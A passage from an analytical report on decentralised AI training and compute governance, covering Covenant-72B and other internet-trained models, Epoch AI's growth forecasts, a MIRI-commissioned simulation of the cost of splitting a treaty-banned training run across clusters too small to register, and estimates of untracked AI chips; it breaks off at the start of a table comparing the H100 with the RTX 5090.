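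The finished model scores about as well as two centrally trained models of similar size, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and the open model K2. It beats both on MMLU and trails both on four other tests. After a short round of post-training, it scored 63.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, against 79.0 for K2's chat version. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, describes it as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

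Matching LLaMA-2 is less impressive than it sounds, because Meta released that model in 2023. By the rule above, LLaMA-2 took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant matched it with a little over half as much. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a run two years later should need only about a ninth. Some of the shortfall probably arises because Covenant's model uses all its parameters for every token, while many newer models use only a fraction. Some may come from training in 17 separate copies. For that many copies, the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for DiLoCo gives a penalty of about twofold, which would put Covenant's quality-adjusted compute near 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, because Covenant used a different method, SparseLoCo, which its developers say does better than DiLoCo, and because Lidin and colleagues attribute the gaps with K2 and LLaMA-2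 mainly to data and training recipes.

Covenant's participants were, at least formally, strangers to one another. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for computing work, and anyone with the hardware could join. A participant could therefore send useless updates or copy someone else's to collect the reward, so a program called a validator tested whether each update reduced the model's error on a small sample of text. It also gave a negative score to any update that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, a sign that the participant had not done the assigned work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At most 20 could be accepted per round.

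Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participant IDs over the whole run. They treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change hands, but one owner could also hold several IDs, so 70 is a count of accounts. The participants were hardly ordinary owners. In *Orion-100B*, a 2026 report on a rival project, Steffen Cruz puts the rent for a machine with eight B200s at about $50 an hour and remarks that almost no one can join on those terms. Eight B200s come to about 20 H100-equivalents, so each node alone would have to register under MIRI's draft. INTELLECT-1's nodes had eight H100s each and would not have had to register if they had worked separately.

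Covenant also could not control how many people took part. Participation was lower than planned, so the team stretched the training schedule, and the run ended at 1.1 trillion tokens, short of its target of 1.2 trillion or more. All updates passed through storage rented from one company, Cloudflare. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* quotes Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, calling the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie." Dare was in a dispute at the time, so his account may be one-sided. But anyone who can change the rewards of a network like this has a good deal of influence over whether its members keep training.

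### Larger models, much less training

Several projects claim to have exceeded the size of Covenant-72B, nearly always by number of parameters. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out how long each model was trained.

Orion-100B is the clearest case, and Cruz is open about it. His company, Macrocosmos, divided a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, each on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and ran three copies of the chain. The model trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of the same chips in one data centre. To save money, Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and Covenant's used nearly 700 times as much. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, Orion would need three and a half years to process the trillion tokens that INTELLECT-1 used.

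Macrocosmos also chose all 48 chips itself. They were in five data centres in the United States, with a typical upload speed of over 850 megabits per second. The company plans to admit strangers and consumer hardware later. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a separate demonstration in which Macrocosmos's system linked the machines of 128 untrusted participants within minutes.

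0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, eight months before Covenant's announcement. It used links of 1 gigabit per second, which the company calls standard consumer bandwidth, though a typical household uploads at a small fraction of that speed. The company also says it has begun to train the model again in public and will release the weights and benchmark results. Until those appear, the claim is difficult to assess.

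Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that Chutes, another Bittensor project, trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four internet-connected nodes, and calls the run a demonstration. In September 2026 Chutes announced an 8-billion-parameter run on RTX 5090 gaming cards. BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) gives the cost as $6,500. At the $1.25 an hour that Cruz gives for an A100, that sum buys roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used for INTELLECT-1. Gaming cards may be cheaper for the same work, but they would have to be 30 times cheaper for the run to match INTELLECT-1.

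Bittensor's replacement for Covenant instead runs training as a series of contests. In Teutonic-I, which ran for 70 days from June 2026, competitors downloaded the current best model, trained it further on their own machines, and submitted the result. If a submission was clearly better on a hidden selection of text, it became the new starting point. Of the 2,163 contests, 203 produced a new best model. The nodes never had to exchange gradients, so slow links hardly mattered. But the scheme discarded the work from the other nine-tenths of the contests, and only one competitor's training could count at a time.

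Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's documentation, reports an average of 62.3 per cent on 11 tests, against 57.6 for Covenant-72B. That would be remarkable for a model an eighth of the size. But nobody has reproduced the scores, and the documentation omits what the training data was, whether it included the test questions, and how much computation was used in total. That total is awkward for a compute cap because it is spread over a chain of owners, who may each have done only a small amount of training.

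The next stage has so far fallen well short of what was advertised. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes the project's leader, known as Const, promising a model with 1 trillion parameters. In late August 2026, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* described the successor to Teutonic-I as a model of about 110 billion parameters that still had random weights, so its training had not begun.

### How far behind the frontier

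Covenant is a thousand times smaller than the largest known runs, and it is also small next to open projects with access to a proper cluster. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and Open Athena plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026. That would take 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant's computation, in about three months.

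According to a December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, the largest training run over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5-fold a year. Epoch calculates that if both trends continued, the gap between them would shrink fourfold each year and close in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Epoch expects the growth to slow before then, because somebody has to supply the chips. It uses two existing networks to estimate how many chips a decentralised project might attract:

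- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4 and other models of its generation.
- Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

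Epoch concludes that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Both comparisons seem generous as forecasts. Folding@home gives each volunteer a separate piece of work that an ordinary computer can handle, while training needs synchronized machines with a lot of memory. Bitcoin's equipment can't train models, so the comparison only shows how much money a network can attract when it pays well. If frontier developers' training runs keep growing 5-fold a year, they would pass 3 × 10^27 FLOP by early 2027, so even a network with Bitcoin's budget would soon be behind again.

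One of Epoch's estimates also looks too optimistic. Epoch estimates that the fast growth could continue for three to six years, because a larger network running for longer could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than today. At 20-fold a year, growth of that size takes only 1.3 to 2.8 years. The growth would therefore end well before 2031, which strengthens Epoch's conclusion.

### How the forecast has fared

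If the largest training run over the internet had kept growing 20-fold a year from the top of Epoch's range, it would have reached about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by October 2026. The largest finished run is still Covenant-72B, which is less than a tenth of that size and was already under way when Epoch wrote. Covenant-72B used eight times the computation of INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, so growth between them was roughly 5-fold a year, no faster than for frontier training runs.

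Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large success could return the field to its earlier growth rate. But that rate partly reflected a very small starting point. Growth of 600,000-fold to 6 × 10^23 FLOP implies that the largest run in 2020 used about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under 20 minutes. Scaling up a run that small by a factor of 20 is much easier than finding 20 times as many machines with eight B200s.

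The Templar network also appears to have been slower than Epoch estimated. Epoch puts its effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed the Covenant run would have taken six days, but it was still running after more than three months. The batch size and round times in the Covenant paper imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times slower than Epoch's figure for a frontier site. Epoch may have used the chips' theoretical speed.

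Even so, a network could break a cap as low as MIRI's by doubling Covenant's total, which would take about five and a half months of uninterrupted training at Covenant's actual speed. Every finished pre-training run in the table with a published size was far above 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft requires prior approval. A network the size of Folding@home could reach 20 times MIRI's cap, or about 3.5 times in quality-adjusted compute if Epoch's estimate of a sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes is right. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, by contrast, is about 2,000 times larger than anything yet trained over the internet.

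### Companies that link their own data centres

Large companies have also begun to train single models across several data centres, because they can afford the chips but struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example in which 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest American power plant, is spread over 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States.

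1. Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days, at 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run so far.
2. Epoch imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are used for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes 1.8 million updates, and each batch must finish in about 4.8 seconds.
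3. The sites exchange full gradients after every batch. To add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, each exchange must take under a quarter of a second.
4. A ring of 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre, carrying 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, would manage it in about 220 milliseconds. Light needs only 24 of those to travel the distance.

The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what the buildings would cost. A run over these links would not need the low-communication methods, because the links would be about a hundred million times faster than a household upload connection.

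Companies already train models across separate buildings and data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96 per cent of the speed it got from the same number of chips in one. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings, and Meta has already trained models there, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026). The cluster's network can connect buildings and regions, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs. Google DeepMind (2026) hopes that its low-communication method will let it use spare chips wherever they are.

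Epoch still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, building across several states requires many permits, and a future training method might need faster communication than distant sites can provide. But utilities are reluctant to commit to very large customers, and requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take more than 55 months to process. Epoch therefore thinks companies will build single sites up to about a gigawatt, and link several only when they want more than 10 gigawatts.

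These sites would be easy to find. Even the smallest in Epoch's example draws 300 megawatts and would hold about 110,000 GPUs, and MIRI considers 100,000 chips easy to locate. The builders would also have to lay thousands of kilometres of cable along major roads. Inspectors would know where the chips were, but they would have to work out which sites were training the same model, possibly in different countries. If two sites each performed 6 × 10^23 FLOP on one model, the run would exceed MIRI's cap, but each site's records would show a total below it.

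## Could a banned model be trained on clusters too small to register?

A banned model could probably be trained on unregistered clusters if nobody noticed the hardware. Robi Rahman simulated such runs for MIRI in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). He found that two clusters of 16 H100s, the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered, would exceed the draft's 10^24 FLOP training limit in about 15 months. The hardware would cost $1.6 million. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, because a run wastes more of its computation as more clusters join, and the resulting model would still fall well short of the frontier.

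### The scenario

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had already described a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and is split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each, so that inspectors who watch only the largest sites miss it. Some researchers call this "structured training", after structuring, the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones that banks do not have to report. Rahman asks whether the clusters could be as small as 16 chips.

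In the scenario, a well-funded AI developer wants to secretly train a model above a legal limit. The developer keeps every cluster at or below the registration threshold and joins them over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. The authorities know that this might happen, so they look for signs of it in electricity use, satellite images and internet traffic, and they inspect suspicious sites. The simulation leaves out that search. It calculates only how well the training would work and what the hardware would cost, so its cost estimates assume that the developer is never caught.

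It also covers only pre-training, and so leaves aside the easier route of post-training a published model.

To estimate costs, Rahman takes the price of a chip, adds 64 per cent for the rest of the server, and then adds 23 per cent of that total for joining the servers into a cluster. An H100 at $25,000 therefore comes to about $50,000, and a cluster of 16 to about $807,000. These figures exclude electricity, rent, staff and training data.

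### Why the run lasts two years

The total computation depends on the length of the run as much as on the number of chips. Rahman allows up to 740 days, a limit he derives from a model that Epoch AI published in 2022. In that model, a very long run is a poor use of time because a developer who waits for faster chips, better algorithms and more money can overtake one who started early.

Suppose these improvements raise the useful computation a developer can do per day at a steady yearly rate g. A run that has to finish on a certain date and lasts T years must start T years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT). Its total computation is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. With separate rates for hardware, software and investment:

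T = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Computation per dollar currently grows 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency threefold, and spending on frontier runs 3.5-fold. So T = 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Under the treaty, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6 per cent a year and software by 50 per cent, while investment grows by 3 per cent. That gives T = 1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030), or 2.03 years.

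Rahman chose these rates after corresponding with the treaty's drafters. Scher and colleagues want to halt algorithmic progress, but he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The more the treaty slows progress, the longer a secret training run remains worthwhile, and if progress stopped completely, the formula would set no limit on the run's length. The violator would then have to weigh the extra time against the growing chance that somebody reports the project.

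### One cluster and two

A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100 chips running at full speed could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 740 days. Each chip performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 740 days are about 64 million seconds.

No cluster trains at full speed. The study's results do not state the share that Rahman assumes, but they imply it. His two-cluster run ends with 1.3 × 10^24 useful FLOP after losing about 20 per cent to inefficiency, so the chips must have performed about 1.6 × 10^24. That is 40 per cent of what two clusters could do in theory, and the same 40 per cent reproduces his results for most of the larger runs. For one cluster:

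16 × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% × 64 million seconds ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

So after two years a single cluster is still about a fifth below the 10^24 cap, while two together exceed it. At this speed, one cluster needs two and a half years to reach the cap and two need about 15 months. On MIRI's assumption of 50 per cent, one cluster needs two years. One owner willing to wait could therefore reach the cap without any distributed training, and adding a second cluster mainly saves time.

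Both runs would be illegal much earlier, once they passed 10^22 FLOP without approval. Scher and colleagues count every operation in the number format used, or the equivalent in 16-bit operations if that is greater. The treaty would also count wasted operations, so the two-cluster run would count as 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP although it achieves only as much as an efficient run of 1.3 × 10^24.

### How the simulation counts losses

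Rahman calculates the useful computation in two steps:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips actually perform. C_local is the computation that a single well-connected site would need to do the same training, and η is the share that survives the losses from spreading the run out. C_quality is quality-adjusted compute, which also allows for a badly proportioned model. Four factors multiply together to give η:

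- The interval between exchanges. The factor is 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of local steps and α shrinks as models grow. A model with 250 billion parameters has an α of about 0.05, so 50 local steps leave about 91 per cent of the computation.
- Compression. The default is 150-fold compression with a loss of 1 per cent. Rahman originally assumed only 16-fold, and raised the figure after the Covenant-72B run achieved 146-fold with little loss of quality.
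- The number of replicas. Averaging many separately trained copies loses far more than the other factors do in most runs, and leaves between 90 and 15 per cent of the computation.
- Compressed activations. This applies only when several nodes share one model.

For the two-cluster run, η is 0.80. This looks pessimistic, because Charles and colleagues found no loss with two replicas once their models reached 2.4 billion parameters. Rahman's penalties are also a little harsher than theirs for large networks. His penalty for 625 clusters leaves 15 per cent of the computation, a 6.6-fold loss, while the formula Charles and colleagues fitted to their tests gives a loss of about 4.6-fold.

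The other penalty, χ, has to do with memory. Any amount of computation has a best ratio of training text to model size. Training a small model on too much text is called overtraining, and a larger model could have reached the same quality with less computation. Rahman takes the ratio from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, and his figures imply an optimum of about 26 tokens per parameter.

A cluster of 16 H100s has enough memory to train a model of about 91 billion parameters. In the two-cluster run, that model would be trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or 33 per parameter. This is 1.3 times the optimum, so χ is 0.98 and almost nothing is lost. Adding clusters increases the total computation but not the memory of each cluster, so the number of tokens per parameter rises. At seven times the optimum, χ falls to about 0.63, and at 51 times, to 0.21.

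### What larger runs cost

The table gives the cheapest runs in the simulation. Each target is the useful computation after efficiency losses but before the penalty for overtraining. The training compute figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Target (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Efficiency η | Overtraining factor χ | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, MIRI's ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
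| 3.3 × 10^24, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25, as for GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25, as for GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26, California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

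Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations multiplies the computation by ten and the cost by more than a hundred. Up to the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model, the cost grows faster than the computation mainly because the number of replicas grows. In the two largest runs, clusters share a model between them, so fewer replicas are needed and η improves. But the table implies that each cluster then performs only about a fifteenth of the operations its chips could manage at 40 per cent of full speed. The study does not explain why, but the chips presumably spend most of their time waiting for data from another site.

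On the same assumptions about price and speed, one H100 performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 740 days. At a single site, a run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 20 chips and cost $1 million, 10^25 would take about 200 and cost $10 million, and 10^26 would take about 2,000 and cost $100 million. Compared with a single site, keeping every cluster below the registration threshold multiplies the cost by about 1.6 at 10^24, by 3 at 10^25 (also Rahman's own estimate) and by 38 at 10^26. The registration rule is a serious obstacle to the largest runs but only a slight one at 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI wants the ban to begin.

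Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 bans training above its threshold or requires small clusters to register, so a company that wanted to avoid their duties would have no reason to split its hardware into pieces of 16 chips. Rahman describes the $31 million and $3.8 billion runs as ways around those laws, but the figures are better read as the price of reaching the same compute totals in a world that had adopted MIRI's registration rule.

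The two laws, like MIRI's draft, count operations performed, so their thresholds are easier to cross than the table suggests. The 34 clusters in the 10^25 run would perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Thirteen clusters would be enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in 740 days, though they would train a worse model.

Connection speed makes a large difference to the cost only when links are very slow. With the average Chinese connection, which uploads at 47 megabits per second, the 10^25 run would cost $34 million instead of $31 million. At 1 gigabit per second it would cost $13 million. The cost would rise to $119 million at 30 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10. Delay hardly matters, because each exchange takes far longer to send than a signal takes to travel.

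### Would the models match the frontier?

Rahman concludes that small clusters could train models above every existing or proposed compute threshold and "as capable as current frontier models". MIRI repeats the claim, using the phrase "frontier-level models", in its summary of the papers it took to a July 2026 workshop.

The claim about thresholds is too broad. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is ten times the highest figure in the table, and costs rise steeply at 10^26 FLOP, so the cap seems safe for now from evasion through clusters too small to register.

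The claim about capability does not fit the study's own figures for quality. Even the most expensive run reaches only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute. That is about what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about one twenty-fourth of the largest runs known by late 2025. A model trained now with GPT-4's compute would be much better than GPT-4 because algorithms have improved, but frontier developers use the better algorithms too. The run that matches GPT-5's compute has less than a third of it after adjusting for overtraining. The 10^26 run costs almost nine times as much as the Llama-sized run ($3.8 billion versus $441 million) but provides only about three-quarters more quality-adjusted compute.

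Rahman thinks quality-adjusted compute is too harsh a measure, because developers overtrain their models on purpose. A smaller model takes less compute to run, and over its lifetime a model usually needs about as much compute for running as for training, to within a factor of ten, so extra training can reduce the total. Llama 3.1-405B itself is at about 1.5 times the optimum by the simulation's rule. But as Rahman says himself, this is an argument for modest overtraining, and the runs that are supposed to rival frontier models have ratios between 21 and 51.

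The DeepSeek-V3 row is more worrying for a ban. Seven clusters and $6.3 million would give 3.3 × 10^24 quality-adjusted FLOP, with little overtraining. Scher and colleagues put two models close to the 2025 frontier in the same range, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The simulated model might still be worse than these, because it is assumed to use all of its parameters for every token, which is a less efficient design. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but a cluster just under the threshold could not hold it, so the simulation assumes a smaller model.

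MIRI's drafters, however, would count a secret run with three times the permitted computation as a failure of the treaty, whether or not the resulting model could match the frontier. In the simulation, such a run costs a few million dollars.

### How much rests on extrapolation

The simulation combines results from published experiments and extends them to runs nobody has tried. The experiments behind its main efficiency factors used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 replicas. According to Rahman, the conclusions extrapolate from these results 10- to 300-fold in model size and up to 250-fold in replicas. He usually assumes performance gets worse beyond the tested range.

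The estimates are much more uncertain for the largest runs in the table than for the smallest. Two replicas are well within the tested range, and the 91-billion-parameter model is only about a quarter larger than Covenant-72B. The seven-cluster run also stays below 16 replicas. The 10^26 run uses thousands of clusters and splits models between sites, which is the part of the method with the least evidence. Under more cautious assumptions about compressed activations, a model split into eight stages keeps only 56 per cent of its computation, which would cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-cluster network by about half. Rahman says the precise figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

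Covenant-72B is the best real test so far, and Rahman treats it as confirmation. It supports his assumptions about communication and compression, but it is weaker evidence about quality because the model only matched one that Meta released in 2023.

Some further assumptions favour the violator:

- Rahman assumes an unlimited supply of good training text. The two-cluster run needs about 3 trillion tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. The 10^25 run would need about 29 trillion. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the 10^26 run would need about 235 trillion, even more than the "tens of trillions" that Rahman mentions. A developer who ran out would have to repeat text, which helps less each time.
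- Every cluster finishes its batch at the same moment and none fails. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can deal with most of this, so it probably matters little for two clusters.
- The project runs undisturbed for two years. Rahman argues that runs of six months would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but the table contradicts him. It lists the cheapest hardware that reaches each target in 740 days, and a quarter of the time gives a quarter of the computation. After six months the two-cluster run would have achieved about 3 × 10^23 useful FLOP.

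More hardware would shorten the run. Six clusters, costing about $5 million, would perform 10^24 FLOP within six months. That is roughly three times the price of a slower run of the same size, but it is still small for a company and trivial for a state.

The Chinchilla formula was fitted to models of up to 280 billion parameters and runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Every entry in the table lies beyond that data, so the penalty for overtraining could be larger or smaller than the simulation predicts. The hardware costs and numbers of clusters would stay the same, because they depend on the useful computation before the adjustment for overtraining.

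### A limit on memory

MIRI responded in April 2026, before the full study appeared, with the post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which describes the gap as a sort of loophole. The treaty already covered such networks, but the owner of one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

To remedy this, a cluster must now also register if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues have added this rule to the text of the agreement, but *Article II*, the version of the definitions on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a threshold only for speed.

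Some accelerators have far more memory for their speed than an H100. A cluster of them can match the speed of 16 H100s with more than three times the memory, so each site can train a larger model with less waste from overtraining. The new limit reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered cluster from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator who wants a larger one has to split it between sites, which is slow and lowers the model's quality.

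The limit also affects some owners who don't intend to break the treaty. A cluster of accelerators with 144 gigabytes each would have to register once it had nine chips, long before it reached the speed limit. Rahman expects little trouble because workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with 640 gigabytes stay below the threshold.

MIRI wrote in April that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many nodes. The study keeps the fivefold figure but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a 10^25 FLOP model. The study's two figures can hardly apply to the same run. A budget 50 per cent above $31 million would buy about 57 clusters of 16 H100s at $807,000 each, less than twice the original 34. Rahman probably compares runs of equal quality when he counts the nodes and runs of equal computation when he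 counts the cost.

If so, the main damage would be to the model's quality. Suppose a violator bought those 57 clusters and trained a 91-billion-parameter model, the largest each could hold. By the simulation's rule, the model would be trained on about 36 times the ideal amount of text. Based on the penalties in the table, its quality-adjusted compute would be a little under 3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6.4 × 10^24 without the memory limit.

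The amendment does not affect the cheapest run, at 10^24 FLOP, which still costs $1.6 million. Its two clusters of ordinary H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory each, and a cluster counts only if it exceeds that figure. The two most expensive runs in the table are also unaffected, because their clusters are at the limit too. The new rule affects the four runs in between.

Other parts of MIRI's reply also apply best to the large runs. The April post argues that a violator would need tens of thousands of nodes, and that technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it, so someone would almost certainly reveal it. The largest run in the published table has fewer than 5,000 clusters, and the run that breaks MIRI's cap has only two, which a handful of trusted people could look after.

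Scher and colleagues also mention lowering the registration threshold to 8 H100-equivalents. On the simulation's assumptions, three clusters of that size would still perform 10^24 FLOP within 740 days, and their 24 chips would cost about $1.2 million. The model would be worse, because half the memory means a model half the size. The quality-adjusted compute would probably be around 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what two clusters of 16 achieve. But the run would still exceed the cap, and the treaty's monitors would have to notice someone acquiring two dozen chips.

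## How many capable chips lie outside large data centres?

Nobody has counted the capable chips outside large data centres. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and most of these probably sit in sites that governments could find quickly. But 80 H100s running for a year can perform 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which MIRI's draft would ban training, and no estimate of the world total is accurate to anywhere near 80 chips. Smugglers have moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, and there are no good figures for chips in small clusters or gaming computers.

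### The world's stock

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips from chipmakers' revenue, chip prices and reports of large orders. In December 2025, its estimate was 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of those were probably running, because buyers need three to six months to install new chips. The stock tripled during 2025. If it has kept growing at that rate, total sales passed 40 million by October 2026.

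The latest published figure is Epoch's estimate of about 20 million physical AI chips in data centres, which the New York Times reported in July 2026 (quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*). That number is expected to double roughly every nine months. Many newer chips are each equivalent to two or more H100s, so the total in H100-equivalents must be well above 20 million.

These figures are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two, and the totals do not subtract retired chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, because it had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The treaty's inspectors would have the manufacturers' records, so they should count chips much more accurately, but outsiders could not check their count to within 1 per cent.

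Ownership is easier to estimate than location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Inspectors could therefore account for some 14 million H100-equivalents by checking five companies' inventories. But these companies spread their chips over many campuses. The largest sites each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, less than 2 per cent of the world's stock, and Epoch AI's list of large data centres covers only a minority of that stock. Scher and colleagues nonetheless think that relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of chips. They rely on a data set of known AI supercomputers, which probably misses small clusters.

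The owners of the other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese firms, AI developers, national laboratories, and businesses that prefer to run models on their own machines. Most of these chips are probably in sizeable data centres too. Epoch does not say how many belong to universities or to firms with a rack or two. Scher and colleagues expect governments to get records of university purchases easily.

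Older chips are harder to trace, because sales records show only the first buyer and cloud companies may resell chips when they upgrade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold between 113,000 and 191,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022. An A100 is worth about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so someone could own 50 of them and stay below MIRI's registration threshold for speed. The newer limit on high-bandwidth memory is much stricter for A100s. Seventeen of the 80-gigabyte version would exceed it, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s.

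### What one per cent of the stock could do

Suppose inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the chips in Epoch's December 2025 estimate. The missing 1 per cent would be 157,000 H100-equivalents. Training in 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform:

157,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 40% × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year

That is four times the largest runs known by late 2025 and twice Aguirre's proposed cap. With 20 million chips, the figure is 2.5 × 10^27, and training in 8-bit numbers would double it. The table works backwards from each limit, assuming 16-bit numbers and 20 million chips.

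| Training run | H100s needed for one year | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for post-training | 8 | 0.00004% |
| 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's ban | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, largest known runs by late 2025 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap | 80,000 | 0.4% |

To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP by counting chips alone, inspectors could miss no more than one chip in 250,000. It is hard to imagine an inventory of commercial goods being that complete. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, they could miss up to one in 250, which seems difficult but conceivable.

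The absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their percentage of the total. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that enough untracked chips for one large training run could undermine a ban even if monitors could see nearly all the rest. Every year before a treaty adds more chips that somebody must later find.

Still, 2 × 10^27 FLOP is an upper limit, since the calculation treats the missing chips as one efficient data centre. A single site with 157,000 H100s would be easy to find. The same chips split into clusters of 16 would fill almost 10,000 rooms and do far less useful work. In Rahman's simulation, 4,706 such clusters achieved about a fortieth of what their chips could have done at a single site. An evader would do better to hide the 157,000 chips in about 160 sites of 1,000 each. Sites of that size can train efficiently, and MIRI is unsure whether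 governments could find them.

The missing chips would probably not all belong to one violator. Some would be broken or in storage, and many would belong to people who had not filled in a form. But a violator with a few million dollars could collect 80 of them.

### Gaming cards

Epoch leaves gaming cards out of its count, as Epoch AI's methodology explains. The strongest of them are surprisingly fast. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card when it went on sale in 2025, compares with the H100 as follows:

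| | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
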